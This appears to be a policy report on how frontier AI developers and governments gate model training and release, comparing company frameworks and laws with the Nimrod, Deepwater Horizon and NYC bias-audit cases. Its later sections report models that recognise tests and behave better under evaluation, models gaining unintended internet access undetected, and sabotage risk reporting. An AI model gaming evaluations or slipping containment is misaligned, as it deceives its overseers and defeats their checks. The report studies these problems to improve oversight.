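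OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier RL run that it expects to make a model much more capable, Altman said in September. It also runs training without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This automatic stop may be the purest criteria gate the company currently uses, because the limit is zero connections, a machine takes the measurement, and no manager has to approve the halt. But it covers only one route to harm. A model that behaves badly inside its sandbox would pass, as would one whose connection the monitor fails to detect.

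Anthropic's Risk Reports cover training as well as deployment, and the company has started to assess risks when it trains a new model. Because there is no model to test yet, an artifact gate is about the most anyone could apply to the model's behaviour, but reviewers can already test the security of the computers that will hold it.

### State laws and the EU Code

In June 2026, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic had backed. In this report's terms, such laws are at most artifact gates, because they require developers to disclose what they do about serious risks but let them decide how much risk is too much.

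California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, but they don't have to wait for a response before using a model internally, so this reporting isn't a gate. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act doesn't set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model.

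SB 53 also requires developers to follow the framework they publish. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above some limit, releasing one breaks the law, so SB 53 can make a voluntary criterion binding. The company still chooses the limit and can change it later if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Because vague promises are harder to break, the requirement gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible.

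The law covers only what a company puts in the document it submits, so companies can also keep their stronger promises in a separate one. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and says that its Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law. The tiers in the Governance Framework do not require a halt to development, so California probably could not enforce the halt that OpenAI promises at the Critical level. Anthropic likewise has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as a sign that Anthropic will, if necessary, submit one thing for the law and another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company needs a stable legal text and wants to revise its own policy more often.

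The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a covered model on the market. They must also set risk acceptance criteria, including measurable risk tiers, and may proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable.

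The Code is thus a mixed gate, with the Model Report as the artifact and the risk acceptance criteria as the limit. It requires a company to set a limit but doesn't specify what the limit should be. This leaves companies a lot of freedom. For example, OpenAI's legal framework, which is also the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code, has detailed tiers for cyber attacks but hardly anything for manipulation. Another text in the Code's format, posted by METR (2025), sets trigger points during development and deployment for lighter and fuller evaluations. Such triggers help keep a company from testing a model only once, just before release, when it has the most reason to want the model to pass.

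The AI Office reviews what companies send it, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act itself. This gives the criterion some outside support that SB 53 lacks. But an official who thinks a company has accepted too much risk would first have to challenge a standard the company wrote.

### Federal rules in the United States

US federal rules were less settled. In June 2026, President Trump's executive order on AI did not go as far as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted. He argued the order should require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

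The same month, the government restricted model releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the restrictions, saying nobody knew what they required. If he was right, they could stop a release but wouldn't be useful as a criteria gate, because a developer can't prepare to meet an unknown condition. Secret or shifting requirements also prevent outsiders from telling whether officials stopped the more dangerous models or just the ones they disliked. Such rules may still prevent harm in an emergency, when officials have evidence of a danger and no time to write a test for it. If they were used regularly, most of the benefit of letting developers prepare would be lost.

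The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a weakness in a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without the evaluation. The Institute concluded that the gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry out evaluations. Even a fully staffed CAISI would produce an artifact, its evaluation, rather than a pass-or-fail decision. The Institute also questioned the plan to build a private industry of assessors. It thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

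In September, six technology chiefs signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press called it self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord did not give the government legal power to stop a release.

### The rules compared

The table lists the main rules. Under nearly all of them, the company's own leadership makes the decision. Only a few have a criterion that two people could apply separately and expect to get the same result.

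| Rule | Step | Document required | Criterion | Who decides | Result of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, High | External release; for cyber, also large-scale internal use | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group | No deployment until safeguards improve |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, Critical | Further development | The same reports | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI's leadership | Halt to development |
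| OpenAI's containment rule | Continuing a training run | None for this check | No connection to the internet | Automatic monitoring | The work stops |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | External release and some internal use | Written justification | Residual risk within "acceptable" levels | OpenAI | No deployment without further safeguards |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | Training and deployment | Risk Report | Benefits justify the risks | Anthropic | No automatic halt |
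| Anthropic's planned trial | Using a new model to improve later ones | None | 14 days have passed | Anthropic | Wait |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | External launch and some large-scale internal use | Safety case | Case shows that the risk is acceptable | Google's internal governance bodies | No launch |
| Meta (2025) | Development and release | Risk assessment | Risk below High for release and below Critical for development | Meta | No release, or a halt to development |
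| Microsoft (2025) | Development and deployment | Risk assessment | Risk sufficiently mitigated | Microsoft's executives | Pause |
| xAI (2025) | Deployment | Test results | Numerical limits | xAI | Model does not meet the condition for deployment |
| SB 53 | External release | Published framework and transparency report | Only what the developer's framework contains | The developer | Possible fine for a missing report or a broken framework |
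| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No approval step | Published safety protocols | None set by the state | The developer | Possible fine for failing to disclose |
| EU Code of Practice | Development, release and use | Framework and Model Report | Risk acceptance criteria set by the company | The company, with review by the AI Office | The company must not proceed until the risk is acceptable |

The most precise limit, on internet access, covers a narrow danger, while the rules for the broadest dangers use words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently". This is partly because nobody has a good way to measure, for example, the chance that a model will help cause a disaster. But vague criteria also suit a company that wants freedom to decide later, and readers can't tell from a policy's text which reason mattered more.

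### Two proposals for shared gates

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each published a proposal for industry-wide gates. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds.

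They argue for sharing the thresholds because a gate that binds every developer would not put the careful ones at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards, and it says that doing so put it at a real disadvantage.

OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model assigns probability *q* to a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), its perplexity on that text is *q*^(−1/*N*). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Lower is better, so a more capable model would cross a threshold by scoring below it.

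Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a developer can compute during training. However, companies can divide the same text into tokens differently, which changes the result. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 2^(−1000) to the same passage. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are 2^5 (32) and 2^4 (16), respectively. The second model looks much more capable, although both predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use and make sure no model had seen it in training.

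OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported, citing TechCrunch. The second limitation is serious because a model could become much better at difficult tasks without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

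Even a perfect perplexity score would determine only when the gate applies. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria for going further to focus on monitorability, meaning whether the developer can reliably monitor what the model does, because it says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The proposal outlines a criteria-based gate but doesn't specify the perplexity at which the first threshold would lie, the test of monitorability, or the passing score. It also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki called on developers to agree on these measures, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reported that Altman called it a "high-level idea"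 whose details would matter a lot.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation instead and lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of development. In June, he had called for a government agency, modelled on how the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft, with the power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. He now wants regulators to have that power over training and internal use as well.

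Under his plan, as Diario TI describes it, frontier companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a risk was unacceptable, regulators could stop the training, internal use or release. The assessment would be an artifact, and the power to block could turn it into a real gate, provided the regulator has a criterion and enough expertise to apply it.

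Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest period he wants in law. The trial may be shorter because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but such a short trial won't show much about what a company would lose by waiting two or three months.

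Amodei's last principle, which he prefers to a cap on computing power, is closest to OpenAI's proposal. It would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He would have a qualified agency such as CAISI set the thresholds and doesn't propose any values himself. His plan is more specific than OpenAI's about who decides and what happens if a model fails, but it leaves the limit just as open.

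Thezvi, a critic, supports independently audited risk reports and says that past reports have revealed alarming and embarrassing things about the companies that wrote them. But he doubts that anyone could specify a required report that a company couldn't game, or that tests and audits would constrain companies. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. This matters for Amodei's plan, which relies partly on those evaluators to check the reports.

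Others think gates are the wrong remedy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. A permanent ban would end arguments about which safeguards are good enough, but it would still need a criterion for deciding, preferably before training, which systems people could not control.

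## When does a required document become a formality?

Most rules that now apply to frontier models require a document from the developer, who usually also decides whether it is good enough. Such a document is a formality if requiring it changes neither which projects pass nor what work people do. Seven conditions make this more likely: the document comes after the decision, its author is responsible for the schedule, no reader can reject it, it describes an earlier version of the system, its text comes from a template, its reviewers lack time or skill, or a bad finding has no consequences.

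AI companies have been writing risk reports for only a few years, and outsiders rarely learn how the work was done. Much more is known about the safety case for a British military aircraft, because an inquiry held after 14 people died established who had written, checked and signed it.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had flown Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and everyone on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

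The aircraft's makers had created the fire hazard in three steps. They fitted a duct for very hot air in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Leaking or overflowing fuel could then reach pipes at around 400 degrees in a compartment in the lower fuselage. The crew could not get to the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

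In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's makers, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team that looked after the fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE delivered its work with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", in many cases with only a vague recommendation to do further work. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified, so BAE had numbered it without properly assessing it.

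BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open, and gave its customer the misleading impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

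The ministry's team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's former leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He said a higher grade would have required further action.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the chapter of *The Nimrod Review* on organisational change, great pressure on the ministry's logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20% in five years also distracted people from airworthiness.

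The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is a strong claim to make in hindsight, since a careful team might have found H73 and still underestimated it. But anyone who read BAE's reports in 2004 could have counted the open hazards and seen that the work was unfinished.

### How the writing goes wrong

A document can affect a decision only while the decision is still open. After that, its author has a conclusion to defend. The Nimrod had been in service for three decades when the safety case became mandatory, so an unfavourable finding would have meant grounding or rebuilding aircraft that the RAF was using in a war. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing military safety cases generally tried to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe.

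He also recommended a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which concedes that some part doesn't quite work as intended and explains why this is acceptable. Its writers avoid uncomfortable facts because facing them could mean a redesign that nobody wants to pay for. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid thought it counterproductive to reconstruct, years later, the safety case that engineers should have written during development. For an old system, they recommended concentrating on hazards that still needed action. A late document can be useful in this way because it can still influence decisions. Similarly, a system card published on release day can help only with the next model.

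It also matters whether the document's author has to deliver the project on time. Every problem such an author reports immediately makes the deadline harder to meet, while the harm from leaving a problem out is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. BAE's work was rushed, and reporting the open hazards prominently would have shown that it wasn't finished. Staff at the ministry, BAE's customer, were also under pressure to save money, so they had little reason to look for more work.

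Having an outsider write the document can make it worse. Haddon-Cave described consultants who wrote very long safety cases, often to justify their invoices, without ever examining the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The people who know a system best often work for the team that wants to finish it. For an AI model, this is probably the team that trained it, so having someone else write the report would remove a conflict of interest but also a lot of knowledge.

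Even a good document goes out of date. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for older aircraft described them as designed and left out the effects of age. In November 2004, while the Nimrod's safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on Nimrod XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". An incident like that is a good test of whether anyone uses a safety case, because people who rely on it will want to know whether its assumptions are still true.

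AI models change much faster than aircraft. A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its sandbox within days. A company that reuses an earlier Safeguards Report, as OpenAI's policy allows, may be relying on an accurate description of a model it no longer runs.

Copying from a template saves time and helps authors remember things, but it also lets them fill in a standard section without thinking about the system at hand. According to Haddon-Cave, some military safety cases followed such a mechanical format that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared them. These safety cases also gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. A template makes this easy because it gives each hazard a row of the same size.

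Diagrams can have a similar effect. Goal Structuring Notation represents a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. Haddon-Cave, who had seen such diagrams that were yards long, warned that people find comfort in complexity, and that authors who start from the claim that a system is safe may arrange everything else to fit it.

### How the reading goes wrong

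If no reader can reject a document, its author has little reason to make the weak points easy to find. An official in California, for example, might notice that a developer's summary of the risks from using its models internally is inadequate and still have no power to hold back the model. The developer could still write a careful summary out of conscience or fear of a later lawsuit.

The Nimrod case shows that formal authority to reject work is not enough. The ministry's team could have refused BAE's work, and QinetiQ could have refused to endorse it. But Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role. Each organisation could see that another was involved, which can make its own check seem less necessary. Having three organisations sign instead of one adds little if none of the signatories has read the reports.

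Reviewers also need time and skill. Kelly pointed out that challenging a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that the skills to challenge it are often missing. A reviewer who can't judge the technical argument can still comment on missing sections or signatures. These comments look like scrutiny, and the author can address them quickly.

This happens outside military aviation too. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors had tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. As Haddon-Cave recounted, Holden suggested that the auditors might lack skill, or might believe that their job was only to check compliance with a safety case that had already been accepted. Even an excellent auditor who believed this would seldom ask whether the safety case was any good.

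Finally, a reader may understand a bad finding and still do nothing. BAE handed over its reports even though hazard H73 was still open. A gate can prevent this with a rule that an open catastrophic hazard stops the process, or at least that a named person must accept the risk. Without such a rule, "further work required" sounds responsible but commits nobody to doing the work. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar weakness.

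These conditions tend to reinforce one another. If a bad finding has no consequences, skilled reviewers will prefer to spend their time on other work, and authors will learn that a copied paragraph does as well as an original one. Conversely, expecting difficult questions from even one strict reader can lead an author to write a better document.

An outsider can look for signs of each condition, but most of the signs also have an innocent explanation.

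| Condition | Sign to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written after the decision | The launch date or contract is older than the first draft, and the document discusses no option that was still open | The team analysed the risks earlier and wrote them up late |
| Author owns the schedule | The person who signs the document also answers for the delivery date, and many open items close just before it | Only one person on a small team knows the system well enough |
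| No reader can reject it | Nobody has ever sent back a draft, and no rule says who could | Authors consult the reviewers early and fix problems before submission |
| Earlier version | The tests predate the last major change, or no revision follows an incident | Someone checked the change and recorded why it didn't matter |
| Copied text | Long passages match another system's document and would still read well with the names swapped | The two systems share the same hazards and safeguards |
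| Reviewers lack time or skill | Approval of a long document comes within hours, or all the comments concern its format | The reviewers had followed the work for months |
| Nothing follows | Serious findings have no owner or deadline, and earlier ones changed nothing | A named official openly accepted the risk |

If an innocent explanation is true, there is usually evidence for it. A team that did its analysis early should have dated notes, and reviewers who followed the work should be able to describe what they objected to. If a company can't produce any such evidence, the sign deserves more weight.

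### Why an empty document can still reassure

An empty document does more harm when people believe it, as they believed the Nimrod's. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this problem probative blindness, which occurs when a safety activity gives people assurance that its evidence doesn't justify. "Probative" is a legal term for evidence that helps to prove something.

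The idea lets people examine an activity without waiting for an accident. They can ask which result would have made them less confident, and whether the activity could have produced it. A review that approves every report regardless of its contents can't justify any increase in confidence. Yet the people involved may feel more confident afterward because they have spent months on the work and several organisations have signed the result. Rae and Alexander thus explain how honest people can produce false assurance. At BAE, though, Haddon-Cave found that managers also withheld information on purpose.

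*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) is a theoretical paper about symbolism and "decoupling", in which paperwork gradually stops matching the actual work. It argues that a safety document can serve several purposes for an organisation, some of which have nothing to do with how the work is done.

Hutchinson and colleagues observe that one such purpose, directly relevant to gates, is to clear an organisational block, such as a contract requirement, so that work can start. For example, a contractor might have to submit a safety plan before entering a site. The plan has served this purpose once the client accepts it, even if no worker ever sees a copy. To the project manager, the document worked, which helps explain why organisations full of sensible people keep such documents. The paper is theoretical, so it proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure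 how common the problem is.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described "fantasy documents", which are plans for disasters that organisations have little experience of and little chance of controlling, such as a very large oil spill or a nuclear war. Clarke argued that these plans mainly serve to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that experts have the danger under control.

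One of Clarke's cases was the response plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the first equipment to a spill wasn't loaded, so the capability described in the plan did not exist that night. Clarke also noticed that planners often make an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by likening it to a familiar one. For instance, planners for a nuclear accident could point to successful hurricane evacuations, although people may behave quite differently when the danger is radiation.

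Clarke's argument applies most strongly where nobody has relevant experience, as with some of the risks in AI developers' reports. No company, for example, has had to regain control of a model far more capable than its staff. A plan for doing so may still be worth writing if the company marks which steps it has rehearsed and which it is only guessing at. However, Clarke selected his cases to develop a theory, so they don't show that most plans for rare disasters are fantasies.

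### A bias audit with no pass mark

The closest test of these ideas in AI is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to select job candidates or employees for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

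The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women. The rates are 40% and 24%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 24/40, or 0.6. In employment discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

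Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 satisfies the audit requirement by publishing it and can keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an unsuccessful applicant might use the figure in court.

The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the summary discloses this. Two honest auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

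In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures are low, but they don't prove that anyone broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If it decides the tool doesn't, it can publish nothing. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

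Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Employers may have fixed or abandoned their biased tools before the audit, which would be good news. But the published audits would look the same if employers with bad results had decided that the law didn't cover them. Wright and colleagues thought employers' discretion might explain the pattern.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered all 116 bias audits that they knew to be public between July 2023 and early November 2024. They reported extensive difficulties in identifying the audits, which is a poor result for a law whose main purpose is publication.

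In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* listed inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, few checks that the department began itself and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. They wrote it for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

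According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Because the companies were the same, the difference came largely from who checked them or how. The Comptroller's findings are also uncertain, since its staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

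The penalties give employers another reason to stay silent. Under New York City's law, a first violation costs at most $500 and each later one up to $1,500. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the department notices. By contrast, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 immediately gives potential litigants a reason to look at its hiring.

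Local Law 144 therefore meets several of the seven conditions. Nobody has to approve the audit, the law sets no consequence for a bad result, and for its first two years few officials checked closely. Unlike in the Nimrod case, the people who must produce the document also decide whether they need one. This should be less of a problem for laws on frontier AI, since there are few frontier developers and they are well known, but it could still be unclear which internal models or uses a law covers.

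### What an unrejected document can still do

Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to dislike safety cases, yet he called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management". He wanted the ministry to keep them, shorten them, write them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe. British regulators took a similar view. The UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod example. The guide that ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors also has an appendix on pitfalls.

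The main argument for requiring a document that nobody rejects is that writing it may make people think. An engineer who has to explain why a hot pipe near a fuel tank is acceptable might realise that it isn't. Senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. But the benefit depends on who writes the document. When a company pays consultants to write the safety case, what they learn may never reach the people who run the system.

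A document also leaves a record that investigators and researchers can use later. BAE's reports recorded that H73 was open, which helped Haddon-Cave establish what each organisation had known or could have known. He criticised three managers at BAE, three people in the ministry's team and two at QinetiQ for their part in the safety case. Before Local Law 144 required bias audits, outsiders had very little data about how hiring tools treated different groups. Under the law, Gerchick and colleagues could at least study 116 documents.

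People who could be blamed by name might write more honestly or more defensively. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises the second possibility for risk registers, the lists in which organisations record their risks and who is responsible for each. It presents as a research question whether staff get so distracted by how the register would look to an investigator that accountability crowds out the work of managing the risks.

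There isn't much research on the benefits of safety cases either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence for them, although supporters have claimed many. Critics have raised plausible objections, including that safety cases may do harm even if one ignores their cost. Much of the evidence on both sides consists of individual examples, which are far from a random sample. The Nimrod's safety case became famous because an aircraft crashed. If writing a safety case had led another team to move a pipe in time to prevent an accident, no inquiry would have reported it.

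## How do criteria gates fail?

If the gate in the Nimrod case had also required a test result, it might have mattered less that nobody read the document. But people still have to choose a limit, run the test and decide what happens after a bad result, and they can get any of these wrong. The criterion may be too vague to apply, or the test may stop separating safe models from unsafe ones. The limit may be lax from the start, or the developer may change it as a model approaches it. A good limit also has little effect if managers routinely waive it.

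Anthropic is the main example here because its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest such policy, and because the company has published each version and written fairly frankly about its trouble applying them. Other developers may have had the same trouble but written less about it.

### A test with no agreed pass

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well had sealed it. They lowered the pressure inside the well. If the cement was holding, the pressure should have stayed down, but in the drill pipe it rose again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew settled on a harmless explanation for the reading, repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow there and declared the test a success. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

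The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither government regulations nor written industry standards explained how to run or interpret this test. The gauge had shown the danger, but nobody had set a reading in advance at which the crew had to stop. The crew therefore had to decide what counted as a pass after seeing a bad result, on a job that was already late and over budget.

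### Anthropic's thresholds of 2023

Anthropic tried to settle such questions ahead of time. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to meet the next level's safeguards.

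After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and found several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

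A delay of three days hardly matters, but Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests to six months. Its reason was fair, since rushing makes testing worse. It also amended the policy to acknowledge that it couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Both changes moved the rule toward what the company was already doing, and one of the lessons it drew was that its policies needed "more flexibility".

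### Tests that stop giving an answer

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Treating a doubtful case as a crossing is a sensible way to apply an imprecise test, and it put the burden of stronger safeguards on the company.

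In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version from the previous autumn.

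This was more cautious than just announcing that the model was below the threshold. It also replaced a criterion that had become too hard to apply with an artifact. Anthropic would write roughly the required kind of report whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, so the threshold no longer decided much.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by the summer, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Suppose the hardest task in a test takes an engineer one day. A model that can do a day's work and a model that could run a research programme for a year would both score nearly 100%, although only the second is near the capability threshold. The two models will pass or fail together wherever the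 developer sets the limit on the score.

A gate that uses several measures can still fail, because the measures may disagree. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful released model at the time. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's general capability index put Model 2 just 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suspected that the index understated Model 2's capability because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and hadn't given it many general skills. A developer that hadn't chosen between the two measures beforehand could use whichever gave the more convenient result.

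A gate also relies on a model's behaviour in a test predicting its behaviour afterward. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment involving more than 100 experts, warns that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its score will overstate its safety. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

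Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that it only partially undermines the alignment tests. Thezvi thinks it could undermine them a lot, particularly for a dangerous model, where the tests matter most. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would catch widespread misbehaviour. If incidents can go undetected for a long time, "no incidents detected" is a weak criterion. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only in a later review prompted by the incidents at OpenAI.

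### Changing the limit as a model gets close

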